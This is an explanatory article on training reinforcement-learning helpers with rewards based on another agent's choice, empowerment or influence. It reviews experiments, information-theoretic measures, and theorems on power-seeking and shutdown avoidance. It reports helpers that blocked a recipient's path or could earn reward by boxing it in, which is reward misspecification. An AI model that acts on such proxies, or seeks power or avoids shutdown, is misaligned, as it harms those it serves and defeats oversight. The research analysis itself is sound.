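# Training agents to widen other agents' choices or to influence their actions

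## Rewards that depend on another agent

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In most of this work, the designer scores each agent on its own task, such as gathering apples or escaping a pursuer. A smaller line of research scores an agent on how many places another agent can reach, how much control that other agent has over its surroundings, or how much its actions change because of what the first agent did. Researchers hope that agents trained this way will learn to cooperate without anyone having to define cooperation for each situation.

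*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a small grid world that shows the problem. The first agent starts to the left of a door, and an apple worth one point lies to the right of it. The second agent starts on the apple's side, where there is a switch that only it can use. The door stays open only while the second agent stands on the switch. The second agent cannot take the apple and gets no points when the first agent does. It sees where both agents are, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still there, but it is not told the first agent's goal.

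The helper is the agent near the switch, and the recipient is the agent behind the door. The designer has to find a reward that brings the helper to the switch anyway.

### Policies and Markov games

In reinforcement learning an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it acts, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes these probabilities so that the agent collects more reward. What it maximises is usually a discounted sum,

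$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.7$ a reward three steps away counts for 0.343 of its value, with $\gamma = 0.1$ for 0.001. This matters to the helper, because it must walk to the switch before anything improves for the recipient, and a low discount factor makes the walk hardly worth taking.

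A Markov game extends this to several agents. It has a set of states, a starting distribution over them, and, for each agent, a set of actions, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for the next state depends on what all $N$ agents do, so what one agent can achieve depends on the others. In the door game, the state includes both agents' positions, the door and the apple, and each agent can step in four directions or stay put. The recipient's reward is one point for the apple. The designer must choose the helper's reward function.

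*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) models a robot that helps a human without knowing the human's goal. The human follows a policy $\pi_h(a \mid s, g)$ that depends on a goal $g$ from a finite set of candidates. The robot's policy $\pi_r(a \mid s)$ does not depend on $g$, so in any given state the robot behaves the same way for every goal the human might hold.

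### Why leave the goal out

The most obvious approach is to give the helper the same reward as the recipient, which requires the designer to know the recipient's reward. Experimenters use this as a supervised baseline for comparison. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that such knowledge is often hard to get, and that people's goals may be ambiguous or even contradictory. A helper could instead infer the goal from behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning, but this requires expert demonstrations, and several goals may explain the same behaviour equally well. In the door game, the recipient also cannot demonstrate walking to the apple until someone has opened the door.

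The designer could also hand-write a reward for helping, such as one point for every step the helper spends on the switch. This works in the room with the door. In a second grid from Franzmeyer and colleagues, the door is always open and the apple lies in a dead end. The helper only has to keep out of the way, so the same reward is irrelevant. They warn that carefully crafted rewards "can easily be misstated". *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes engineered rewards in general for being specific to one task and producing brittle solutions.

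With an intrinsic reward, the designer instead rewards the agent for some general quantity, such as novelty or control, that has a meaning in any environment. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes intrinsic motivation as reward functions that let agents learn useful behaviour across a variety of tasks, sometimes with no reward from the environment. The helper in the door game gets no reward from the environment, but the agents in the paper generally receive the intrinsic reward in addition to a task reward.

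There are two arguments for rewarding an agent for widening another agent's options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), point to the board game Othello, where players made a breakthrough in strategy once they saw the importance of mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Having more moves is better on average, whatever the plan. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policy for most reward functions goes where more future states remain available. A helper that widens the recipient's options is then likely to be doing something the recipient would have sought for itself. But because the theorem covers only most reward functions, it doesn't guarantee this for any particular recipient, as Franzmeyer and colleagues concede.

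### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

These papers measure options, control or influence using three quantities from information theory. One example can illustrate all three. A recipient stands on an icy strip and pushes left or right. It slides the way it pushed nine times in ten, and the other way one time in ten.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

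If the recipient pushes left half the time, it is equally likely to end up on either side, and the entropy of its position is 1 bit. If it always pushes left, it ends up on the left with probability 0.9, and the remaining 0.47 bits of entropy come entirely from the ice.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution $P$ departs from a reference distribution $Q$:

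$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose the recipient pushes left or right with equal probability. An observer who missed the push assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to the recipient's two possible positions. Let $Q$ be this distribution, and let $P$ be the distribution once the observer knows that the push was to the left, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is $0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2 = 0.53$ bits. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

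Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\, D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\big).$$

For the recipient that pushes each way half the time, the position has an entropy of 1 bit when the push is unknown and 0.47 bits when it is known, so the mutual information between push and position is 0.53 bits. The right-hand form gives the same answer, because a push in either direction shifts the distribution of positions by 0.53 bits.

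Two properties of mutual information cause problems for rewards based on it. First, it cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so an agent whose actions never vary shares no information with anything. Second, it does not change when the values of a variable are relabeled. If the ice reversed the pushes, so that a push to the left sent the recipient right nine times in ten, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits, but a recipient unaware of the reversal would mostly go where it did not mean to. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, similarly, relabeling which goal leads to which outcome can reduce the chance of attaining each goal to zero without changing the mutual information between goal and trajectory.

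### Empowerment

Empowerment turns mutual information into a measure of control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, also in a second paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by treating an agent's actions as messages that it sends through the world to its own sensor. The dynamics of the world are the channel, in the engineer's sense: they fix the probability of each later reading given each sequence of $n$ actions. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information it could carry under any way of choosing the actions:

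$$\mathcal{E}_n(s_t) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s_t).$$

Here $n$ is the horizon, the number of steps ahead. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) writes the same quantity as a maximised average KL divergence. This form makes it clear that empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same next state, however many actions the agent has.

When actions have deterministic results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, which gives $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ and $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid. An immovable box blocks some cells and lowers the five-step value to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because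 the agent also controls where the box ends up. That gain disappears if the agent cannot perceive the box. The original definition measures outcomes through the agent's own sensor, whereas later work on helpers generally uses the state of the environment.

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do. On the ice, the recipient reaches the maximum by pushing each way half the time, so its empowerment is 0.53 bits. If it actually pushes left nine times in ten, push and position share only 0.21 bits, and if it always pushes left, they share none. Its empowerment is 0.53 bits in every case, because it could still push the other way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that the action distribution that achieves the capacity differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent acts on.

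Computing the maximum takes a lot of computation, so many experiments drop it and use the mutual information under a given policy. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this effective empowerment and define it over a horizon of $H$ steps as $I(A_{0:H-1}; S_H \mid S_0 = s)$. The values 0.21 and 0 above are effective empowerment.

Neither version measures how useful the control is. A panel of ten independent lamps gives its user ten bits of control and a door lock gives one, even if the user only wants to get out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant that maximises empowerment may therefore choose an interface that gives the human broad influence over irrelevant details instead of one through which they could attain every goal they might hold.

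### Four rewards and what they require

These rewards differ in which agent they measure and in how much the rewarded agent must know. The recipient's choice is the variety of states it can reach or is likely to reach. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid worlds, the helper estimates this choice from observation alone, by recording how often each state follows another. In their foraging and tag games, though, they computed the reward directly from the recipient's policy, so those results do not test the estimate from observation.

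The recipient's empowerment requires more to estimate because it depends on actions as well as states. Yang and colleagues estimate it by simulation. For each action available to the recipient, they run many short rollouts that begin with that action and continue with random moves by everyone, and they tally where the recipient ends up. They then average the KL divergence of each action's tally from the tally pooled across all actions. The calculation requires a simulator and a list of the recipient's actions. It does not use the recipient's actual policy, although the definition does.

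Jaques and colleagues give an agent, the influencer, an influence reward based on how much its action changes another agent's action probabilities. Calculating this reward requires knowing how the other agent would have responded to actions the influencer did not take. In the first experiments, the influencer had access to the other agent's policy, and in later ones it learned a model that predicts the other agents' actions.

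Finally, a designer can add up the empowerment of several agents. Yang and colleagues tried this with a user and a bystander, an agent in the same environment whom the helper is not otherwise trained to help. They note that the helper must then know every bystander's action set, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. They credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but that paper defines "joint empowerment" as the capacity of the channel from all agents' combined actions to the next state, which is a different quantity. Suppose a door opens only if two agents press at once, and both normally press. Each can decide alone whether the door opens, so each has one bit of empowerment and the sum is two bits. The joint capacity is one bit, because the door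 has only two states.

| Reward | Whose quantity it is | What the rewarded agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's choice | The recipient's | Which states follow which, from observation; for the simplest version, the recipient's policy or an estimate of it |
| Recipient's empowerment | The recipient's | The recipient's possible actions, and a simulator or model of the environment |
| Influence on another's actions | The influencer's effect on the influenced agent | The other agent's policy, or a learned model of it |
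| Summed empowerment | Each counted agent's own, added together | The possible actions of every agent in the sum, and a simulator or model |

Choice and empowerment rewards depend on what the other agent can do, whereas an influence reward depends on what one does to the other agent. Shah and colleagues make this distinction for their altruistic agents, which maximise another agent's empowerment rather than their own ability to affect that agent's state. In the door game, a helper on the switch earns an empowerment reward because the recipient could now walk through the door, and a choice reward as long as the recipient's policy gives it some chance of doing so. An influencer on the same switch earns a reward only if the recipient moves differently because of what the influencer did. Making the recipient swerve to avoid a collision earns as much as making it set off for the apple, provided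 the recipient's action probabilities shift by the same amount.

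## How another agent's choice is measured and turned into a reward

To reward a helper for how much choice the recipient has, the designer must measure that choice in every state of the game. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three formulas for this. They start with the recipient alone in its environment, following a policy $\pi_R$ that it has already learned, and then add the helper.

The method assumes that the recipient is Boltzmann-rational, which means that it takes better actions more often but never rules an action out. In the usual form of such a policy, the probability of action $a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the recipient can expect after taking $a$ in state $s$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how often it takes inferior actions. The method needs some randomness of this kind because a fully predictable recipient in a deterministic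 world would have only one possible future state at any horizon, whether or not the door was open.

### Discrete, entropic and immediate choice

Discrete choice counts the states in which the recipient could be at a horizon of $n$ steps:

$$DC^n(s_t) = \big|\{\, s : P(S_{t+n} = s \mid \pi_R, s_t) > 0 \,\}\big|.$$

Suppose the recipient in the door game could be in any of three cells at the horizon while the door is closed, and opening the door adds three more. Discrete choice then rises from 3 to 6. The count ignores probabilities, so a cell the recipient enters once in a million attempts adds as much as one it enters every other time. The count is also impractical in large environments, and in continuous ones it cannot be obtained by observation because hardly any state occurs twice.

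Entropic choice replaces the count with the entropy of the same distribution:

$$EC^n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n} \mid \pi_R, s_t).$$

Entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible values, so entropic choice is at most the logarithm of discrete choice, and the two are equal when all the reachable states are equally likely. If the recipient is equally likely to be in each cell open to it, opening the door raises entropic choice from $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits to $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits. If the recipient goes through the open door only one time in ten, and is equally likely to be in each of the three cells on whichever side it ends up, entropic choice rises only to 2.05 bits, and the helper gets less than half as much credit for opening the same door. However, a designer can estimate entropic choice by sampling, without finding every reachable state.

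Immediate choice simplifies this further with two assumptions. The horizon is a single step, and no two actions lead to the same next state. If each action also has a certain result, every possible next state corresponds to one action and has that action's probability. The entropy of the next state is then just the entropy of the recipient's policy:

$$IC(s_t) = H\big(\pi_R(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

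Computing immediate choice requires no model of the environment, only the recipient's action probabilities or an estimate of them. It assumes that each action leads to a different next state, which is false next to a wall. In the corner of a grid, two of the four moves are blocked, so three of the five actions, including standing still, leave the recipient where it is. If the recipient picks all five equally often, its immediate choice is 2.32 bits, but its entropic choice over one step is only 1.37 bits.

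### Keeping the helper's own movements out

The state contains both agents' positions, so the entropy of the future state also grows when the helper moves at random. If the recipient has three equally likely cells and the helper wanders so that it is equally likely to end up in any of four cells of its own, the entropy of the joint state rises from 1.58 to 3.58 bits. A helper with this reward would gain two bits by wandering and only one by opening the door.

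Franzmeyer and colleagues solve this by conditioning on the helper's actions over the same $n$ steps:

$$EC^n(s_t) = H\big(S_{t+n} \mid A_H^{t:t+n-1}, \pi_R, s_t\big).$$

By the chain rule, the conditional entropy of the future state given the helper's actions equals the joint entropy of the state and those actions, minus the entropy of the actions. If four equally likely action sequences took the wandering helper to its four cells, the joint entropy would be 3.58 bits. Subtracting 2 bits for the helper's actions leaves 1.58 bits from the recipient. Conditioning removes only the randomness in the helper's actions, so this measure still includes other noise, which empowerment excludes. A lamp that flickers on its own adds up to one bit if the state includes it, and slipping on ice also adds entropy.

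The helper computes the conditional entropy from observation by building a transition matrix. For each pair of states, it counts how often the second follows the first and divides by the number of visits to the first. If the recipient has been in one cell 40 times and moved to its neighbour on 10 of those occasions, the estimated probability of that step is 0.25. The $n$-th power of the matrix gives the probabilities for $n$ steps ahead. In that matrix's row for the current state, the number of nonzero entries is discrete choice and the entropy is entropic choice.

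The calculation also requires the helper's own future actions, since each possible sequence of them could lead to a different distribution for the recipient. With five actions, there are 125 sequences over three steps and nearly ten million over ten. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the helper stays put for all $n$ steps, which leaves one sequence to consider.

This assumption affects which behaviour the helper gets credit for. When the helper stands on the switch, the door counts as open for the whole horizon. When it stands one step away, the door counts as closed throughout, although the helper could open it on the next move. A helper in the middle of a narrow corridor counts as a permanent obstacle, so it has a good reason to step aside. But a helper that would open one door now and another just as the recipient arrives gets no credit in advance for the second.

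The matrix also depends on which steps the recipient has already taken. If the recipient has never walked through the door while the helper was learning, the matrix contains no such step, and standing on the switch appears worthless. For that to change, the helper has to step on the switch by chance, and the recipient has to wander through the door while the helper is there. Even then, a transition with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a hundred observations.

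At each step, the helper's reward is the recipient's current choice, estimated using whichever of the three measures the designer picked. The helper learns the policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards.

Suppose the switch is three steps away, and opening the door raises entropic choice from 1.58 to 2.58 bits. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the helper's expected total is 5.28 if it never moves and 6.43 if it walks to the switch and stays there. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the totals are 1.761 and 1.762, a difference that training noise would easily hide.

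### A recipient that knows what it wants

Entropic and immediate choice depend on what the recipient is likely to do, and a recipient with a clear purpose is predictable. If it takes each of five actions with probability 0.2, its immediate choice is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. If it takes one action with probability 0.96 and each of the others with probability 0.01, its immediate choice is about 0.32 bits. In the second case it can still take any of the five actions, but one is much better than the rest. For a Boltzmann-rational recipient, these probabilities arise when the best action is worth 4.56 temperature units more than each alternative, since $e^{4.56}$ is about 96.

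The door game shows how this can make the reward penalize the help it is meant to encourage. While the door is closed, the recipient has no reason to prefer any of its three cells and moves among them at random, so its entropic choice is 1.58 bits. Once the door is open, it heads for the apple. Suppose that at the horizon it is in the apple's cell with probability 0.96 and in each of the other five cells with probability 0.008. Its entropic choice is then 0.34 bits. The helper did what the recipient needed, but its reward fell by more than a bit. Under discrete choice, the reward would still have risen from 3 to 6, because a Boltzmann-rational recipient keeps some chance of reaching every cell.

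Immediate choice also has the opposite fault: it can be high when nothing the recipient does matters. If a recipient is boxed in on all four sides, each of its five actions leaves it where it is. All five actions then have the same value, so a Boltzmann-rational recipient picks each equally often. Its immediate choice is 2.32 bits, the highest possible with five actions, while its discrete choice is a single state. A helper rewarded for immediate choice would therefore earn the maximum reward for boxing the recipient in.

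Neither case proves that training will go wrong. When the horizon is short or the recipient is still far from its goal, several routes may be about equally good, so entropy may still rise with the number of options. But the designer cannot assume that higher entropy means more freedom without knowing something about how purposeful the recipient is, and the reward was meant to work without the designer knowing the recipient's purpose.

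### The theorem about keeping options open

Franzmeyer and colleagues base their case for choice on the theorem mentioned earlier, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The theorem concerns a single agent choosing between two actions. The agent follows an optimal policy in an environment with finitely many states, each with a reward. For every policy, Turner and colleagues list how often the agent will visit each state, discounting later visits. The options an action leaves open are the lists still available after the agent takes it.

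Their proposition compares an action $a$ with an action $a'$ under two conditions. First, the options after $a$ must contain a copy of the options after $a'$, meaning that some way of swapping pairs of states turns every list available after $a'$ into a list available after $a$. Second, from its current state the agent can reach the states that lie beyond $a$ and $a'$ only through those actions or equivalent ones. Under these conditions, if the rewards in any reward function are reassigned to the states in every possible order, at least as many of the resulting functions make $a$ the better action as make $a'$ the better action. This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem. The result holds at every discount rate.

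For example, a patient agent stands at a fork where the left passage leads to one room and the right passage leads to a choice of two. The agent will stay for good in whichever room it enters, and the three rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in one of six possible orders. The room worth 3 points is on the left in two of the orders and on the right in four, so going right is optimal in two thirds of the orders.

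Turner and colleagues call the required symmetries "hard-to-satisfy". For example, if the left passage were one step longer than the right, the lists would no longer match and the proposition would not apply. They prove a more widely applicable version for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. This version depends only on where an agent can end up, not on the steps it takes to get there.

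They also show that the route with more options can be worse for most goals. In an appendix, they describe a junction where one branch keeps more end states open than the other. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best end state on the wider branch is worth 3/4 on average, compared with 2/3 on the narrower one. Yet the narrower branch is optimal with probability 2/3, because the wider branch is a detour for most reward functions.

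The same kind of calculation indicates how much the recipient gains from extra options. The best of $k$ such random rewards averages $k/(k+1)$. Doubling the number of end states from three to six raises this average from 0.75 to 0.86, and doubling it again raises the average to 0.92. Each doubling adds one bit of entropic choice if the states are equally likely. A helper rewarded in bits would therefore have as much incentive to provide the second doubling as the first, though the recipient gains less from it on average.

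The theorem covers optimal policies, whereas the recipient is only Boltzmann-rational. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up, narrows this gap by extending the result to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, including rules that choose better outcomes with higher probability. Both results concern the options available to an agent, which discrete choice is meant to count. Neither gives a reason to reward unpredictable behaviour by the recipient, as entropic and immediate choice do.

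### From most goals to one recipient

Counting permutations gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues point out that some arrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this a central objection. He objects to using such theorems to predict that advanced AI systems will seek power over people, but the objection also applies to helpers. He gives the example of an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but it will still choose shutdown because, in Thorstad's words, the agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof" (an involution is a rearrangement that swaps pairs of states).

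The recipient in the door game is in the same position. It wants the apple, so the helper's usefulness to it doesn't depend on what it would want if someone shuffled the rewards. One can still defend the argument as a claim about what the designer doesn't know. If every arrangement of goals seems equally likely, opening up more states is a good bet. But how good a bet it is depends on whether the goals really are equally likely. People in a burning building mostly want the exit, and a helper that knew this would give the exit more weight than any of the hundreds of other cells.

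Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a version of the claim and specifies what ignorance has to mean for it to work. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random and without favouring any outcome over another. He distinguishes two ways in which one situation can offer more options than another. In inclusion, the agent keeps every option it had and gains at least one more. The larger set can never leave the agent worse off, whatever its goal, and the agent is more likely than not to choose it. In permuted inclusion, the larger set only has to contain a relabeled copy of the smaller one, and Tarsney proves only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller.

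One of his examples shows why the larger set need not attract more agents. An agent can accept a gamble with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes A, B and C, or it can choose between two other gambles, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Outcome C has the same chance in all three gambles, so only the preference between A and B matters. Agents that prefer A take the single gamble, agents that prefer B choose from the pair, and with random goals the two groups are equally large. The second gamble in the pair benefits only agents that would have chosen the first if the second weren't available.

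For the helper, this distinction seems to matter more than the size of the gain. When the helper opens the door and changes nothing else, the recipient keeps its three cells and gains three more. Suppose the helper could instead lock the recipient out of its three cells and let it into six others. If the accessible cells are equally likely, entropic choice again rises from 1.58 to 2.58 bits, so the reward is the same. But if the recipient's goal is equally likely to be in any of the nine cells, the exchange has a two-in-three chance of giving the recipient access to its goal and a one-in-three chance of taking that access away. Tarsney concludes more broadly that options involving such trade-offs often cannot be ranked by power without information about the agent's goals.

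Even adding actions without removing any is safe only for a recipient that chooses well. If a Boltzmann-rational recipient is 96 times as likely to take its best action as each of four equally poor alternatives, it takes the best action with probability 0.96. With 99 such alternatives, that probability falls to 0.49. A recipient that maximised its utility would ignore the added actions, but Franzmeyer and colleagues do not assume that recipients do so.

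Thorstad's other objection concerns what counts as an option. He imagines adding a region called Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, even if the agent does nothing there but count sheep. Thorstad argues that one must either accept this conclusion or admit that a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states no longer supports the argument. Rewarding a helper for discrete choice raises the same problem, because the measure counts each state separately, however similar the states are. The helper would earn more reward by shutting the recipient in a yard divided into a hundred identical cells than by letting it move freely through a house with ten different rooms. The designer could reverse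 that ranking by dividing each room into twenty cells.

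## What helpers trained on another agent's choice did

In work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helpers in a foraging game, a game of tag, a game in which two consumers share resources, and two small grid worlds. They judged each helper by how well the recipient did at its own task, not by how much choice the recipient had. The helpers did about as well as a supervised baseline in foraging and resource sharing, and better in tag. But on one of the grids, some helpers kept the recipient away from the place it was trying to reach.

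### Opening a door and keeping out of the way

Before training any helper, Franzmeyer and colleagues checked their three measures of choice on a grid where the recipient was alone and moved at random. The measures gave similar maps, with choice highest away from the walls and lowest in the dead end. A sensible measure should give this result, but the recipient had no goal, so the check could not show how the measures score a recipient whose goal makes its actions predictable.

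They then trained the recipient to seek the apple using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. During this stage the other agent moved at random, so in the door game it sometimes stood on the switch. Once the recipient had learned, they froze its policy and trained the helper, also with Q-learning. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. The outcome was whether the recipient got its apple.

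In the door game, with longer horizons and higher discount factors, the helper learned to walk to the switch and stay there, and the recipient got the apple. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, the helper developed no coordinated behaviour and the recipient failed to get the apple.

The discount factor matters because the helper has to walk to the switch before the door opens. The horizon matters because the recipient may not be near the door. If the recipient is two steps from the doorway, opening the door adds nothing to the states it can reach in one step. In three steps it could reach the doorway and the cell beyond, and in twelve it could reach most of the far side. With a horizon of one step, the helper gets no reward for opening the door until the recipient is next to the doorway.

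On the second grid, Dead End, the helper only has to stay out of the narrow corridor that leads to the apple, so it passes the test even if it wanders off or stands in a corner. With a high discount factor, the helper kept well away from the recipient's path when the horizon was long, but when the horizon was short, it walked to the mouth of the corridor and stood there, blocking the recipient.

### How a short horizon led the helper to block the corridor

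The helper blocked the corridor because the recipient has little choice of where to go in a single step there. In a simplified version of the grid, a room of twelve cells opens onto a corridor of three, with the apple in the last one. From the open part of the room, the recipient can reach five cells in one step, counting the one it is in. From each of the first two corridor cells it can reach three, and from the last only two.

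Suppose the recipient is one step from the cell in front of the corridor. If the helper stays away, the recipient walks in and remains by the apple, and its discrete choice over the following steps is 5, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2 and so on. If the helper is already standing in the corridor's entrance, the recipient gets stuck in front of it. The helper then occupies one of the recipient's five cells, so the recipient's discrete choice is 5, 4, 4, 4 and so on.

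With a discount factor of 0.7, the helper's total is 12.6 if it stays away and 14.3 if it blocks the corridor. Blocking immediately takes one cell away from the recipient but prevents larger losses on later steps. With a discount factor of 0.1, the totals are 5.53 for staying away and 5.44 for blocking, because the later losses hardly count. The failure therefore requires a high discount factor. A helper with a short-sighted measure of choice has more reason to keep the recipient out of the corridor when it gives more weight to later steps.

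A twelve-step horizon reverses the result. The recipient could then reach every free cell from anywhere in the room or the corridor, since it could walk into the dead end and back out. If the helper stands in a corner of the room, the recipient can reach 14 cells. If the helper stands in the mouth of the corridor while the recipient is in the room, the recipient can reach only the room's 12 cells, because the calculation treats the helper as a permanent obstacle. Blocking the corridor therefore reduces the helper's reward by two cells' worth on every step.

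The helper found a good policy for the reward it was given, so poor training doesn't explain this failure. The reward counted the recipient's walk to the apple as a loss. The theorem about keeping options open doesn't support this kind of reward, because it compares everything an agent could go on to do after an action, not the number of cells it could step into next.

Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a sufficiently long horizon and a high discount factor, a combination that worked on both grids. They compare choosing these settings to tuning the temperature in single-agent methods that reward randomness. But the horizon needed depends on the map. If a hall of 60 cells opens onto a dead-end corridor 30 cells long, a recipient at the dead end can reach only 13 cells in twelve steps, while from the middle of the hall it can reach all 60. A helper with a discount factor close to 1 would again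 gain by keeping the recipient in the hall. A designer could notice this by watching whether the recipient reaches its goal, but would need to know the goal to do so.

Helpers rewarded for discrete choice and helpers rewarded for entropic choice behaved alike. A recipient heading for its apple has lower entropy, but on these grids, at least, that did not stop the helper from opening the door. The horizon and discount factor determined what the helpers did.

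Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), an earlier method that rewards the helper for an estimate of the recipient's empowerment. In the door game, AvE opened the door with a horizon of 3 but not with 1 or 12. In Dead End, it left the corridor clear with a horizon of 1 but blocked it with 3 and 12. None of these horizons worked on both grids, whereas one setting of the choice reward did. This is only modest evidence for the choice reward, because it comes from success or failure on two small maps that the reward's designers drew themselves.

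### Foraging with a partner

The foraging game requires more active help. Two agents move on a grid with apples and can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained two agents together, with an equal reward for each apple. They then froze one agent's policy and made that agent the recipient. They trained the helper from scratch, rewarding it only for the recipient's immediate choice and not for apples.

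They first checked whether immediate choice was any guide to how well the recipient was doing. They paired the recipient with a partner that moved at random and then with one that had learned to cooperate:

| Partner | Recipient's immediate choice | Recipient's normalized reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.1% | 4.0% |
| Cooperative | 55.3% | 94.3% |

The recipient's choice was almost three times as high with the cooperative partner. This was not obvious in advance, because a recipient pursuing a goal is predictable, and a good partner might have made it more so. One possible explanation is that a recipient with a useless partner spends much of its time waiting beside an apple, and an agent that nearly always stands still has little immediate choice. With a good partner, it soon collects the apple and can move on. We can't tell from the two averages whether this happened.

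Comparing only a very bad partner with a very good one also doesn't establish that more choice always means more apples. A helper might have found some other way to make the recipient's actions unpredictable, such as hovering where the recipient could not tell which apple to go for, so the trained helper is the more important test. With it, the recipient collected almost as many apples as with the supervised baseline, and far more than with a random partner. In this game, maximising immediate choice led to useful cooperation.

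Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the helper's reward directly from the recipient's policy, so that errors in estimating choice would not affect the results. The helper would lack this advantage in most real settings. The transition matrix that worked on the small grids would be impractical here, because two agents and three identical apples on an 8-by-8 grid can be arranged in more than 150 million ways, and the helper would have to see each arrangement several times.

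The helper could instead learn to predict the recipient's actions by watching it, but a model tends to spread its predictions over many actions in situations it has rarely seen, so it may overestimate the recipient's choice. For a purposeful recipient whose immediate choice is 0.32 bits, a model that gives all five actions equal probability would estimate 2.32 bits. The helper could then earn more reward by steering the recipient into situations the model has rarely seen than by helping it.

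Access to the policy also weakens the claim that the helper does not know the recipient's goal. A Boltzmann-rational recipient's action probabilities reveal how much better it considers one action than another. If it chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the first is worth one temperature unit more to it than the second. The helper sees only the entropy of these probabilities, which is 0.84 bits whichever action the recipient prefers. The helper therefore can't learn from the reward what the recipient wants, but it can learn how much the next move matters to the recipient. A helper that could only watch the recipient would have to infer this from its behavior.

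### Sharing resources between two consumers

In the resource game, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the failure rate for two consumers who depend on shared resources. The rate was 0.336 with a random helper, 0.081 with a supervised baseline, and between 0.071 and 0.082 with the versions of the choice reward. Both kinds of training led to roughly three quarters fewer failures than the random helper.

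These rates suggest that the choice reward worked about as well as supervision in a game with more than one agent to serve, but the lowest rate does not establish that it worked better. If each rate is a share of independent trials, it would take more than 5,000 trials per helper to reliably distinguish 0.071 from 0.081. Even then, another training run of the same method might produce a helper whose rate differs by more than that. Comparing the best of several versions with a single baseline also favors the choice reward.

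### Guarding a fleeing agent

In Tag, three chasers pursue the recipient in a continuous arena, and the recipient loses points when they catch it or it leaves the arena. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the chasers and the recipient without helpers, froze their policies, and then added three helpers. Each helper's reward was the recipient's immediate choice, again calculated from the recipient's policy, minus a small penalty for crossing the boundary. The helpers could see everyone, but neither the chasers nor the recipient could see them.

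The helpers learned to shield the recipient by placing themselves between it and the chasers. The chasers caught the recipient less often with these helpers than with no helpers, with helpers that moved at random, or with helpers trained only on the boundary penalty. The last comparison shows that the protection did not come from the penalty alone. The helpers also did better than a supervised baseline whose reward depended on whether the recipient was caught.

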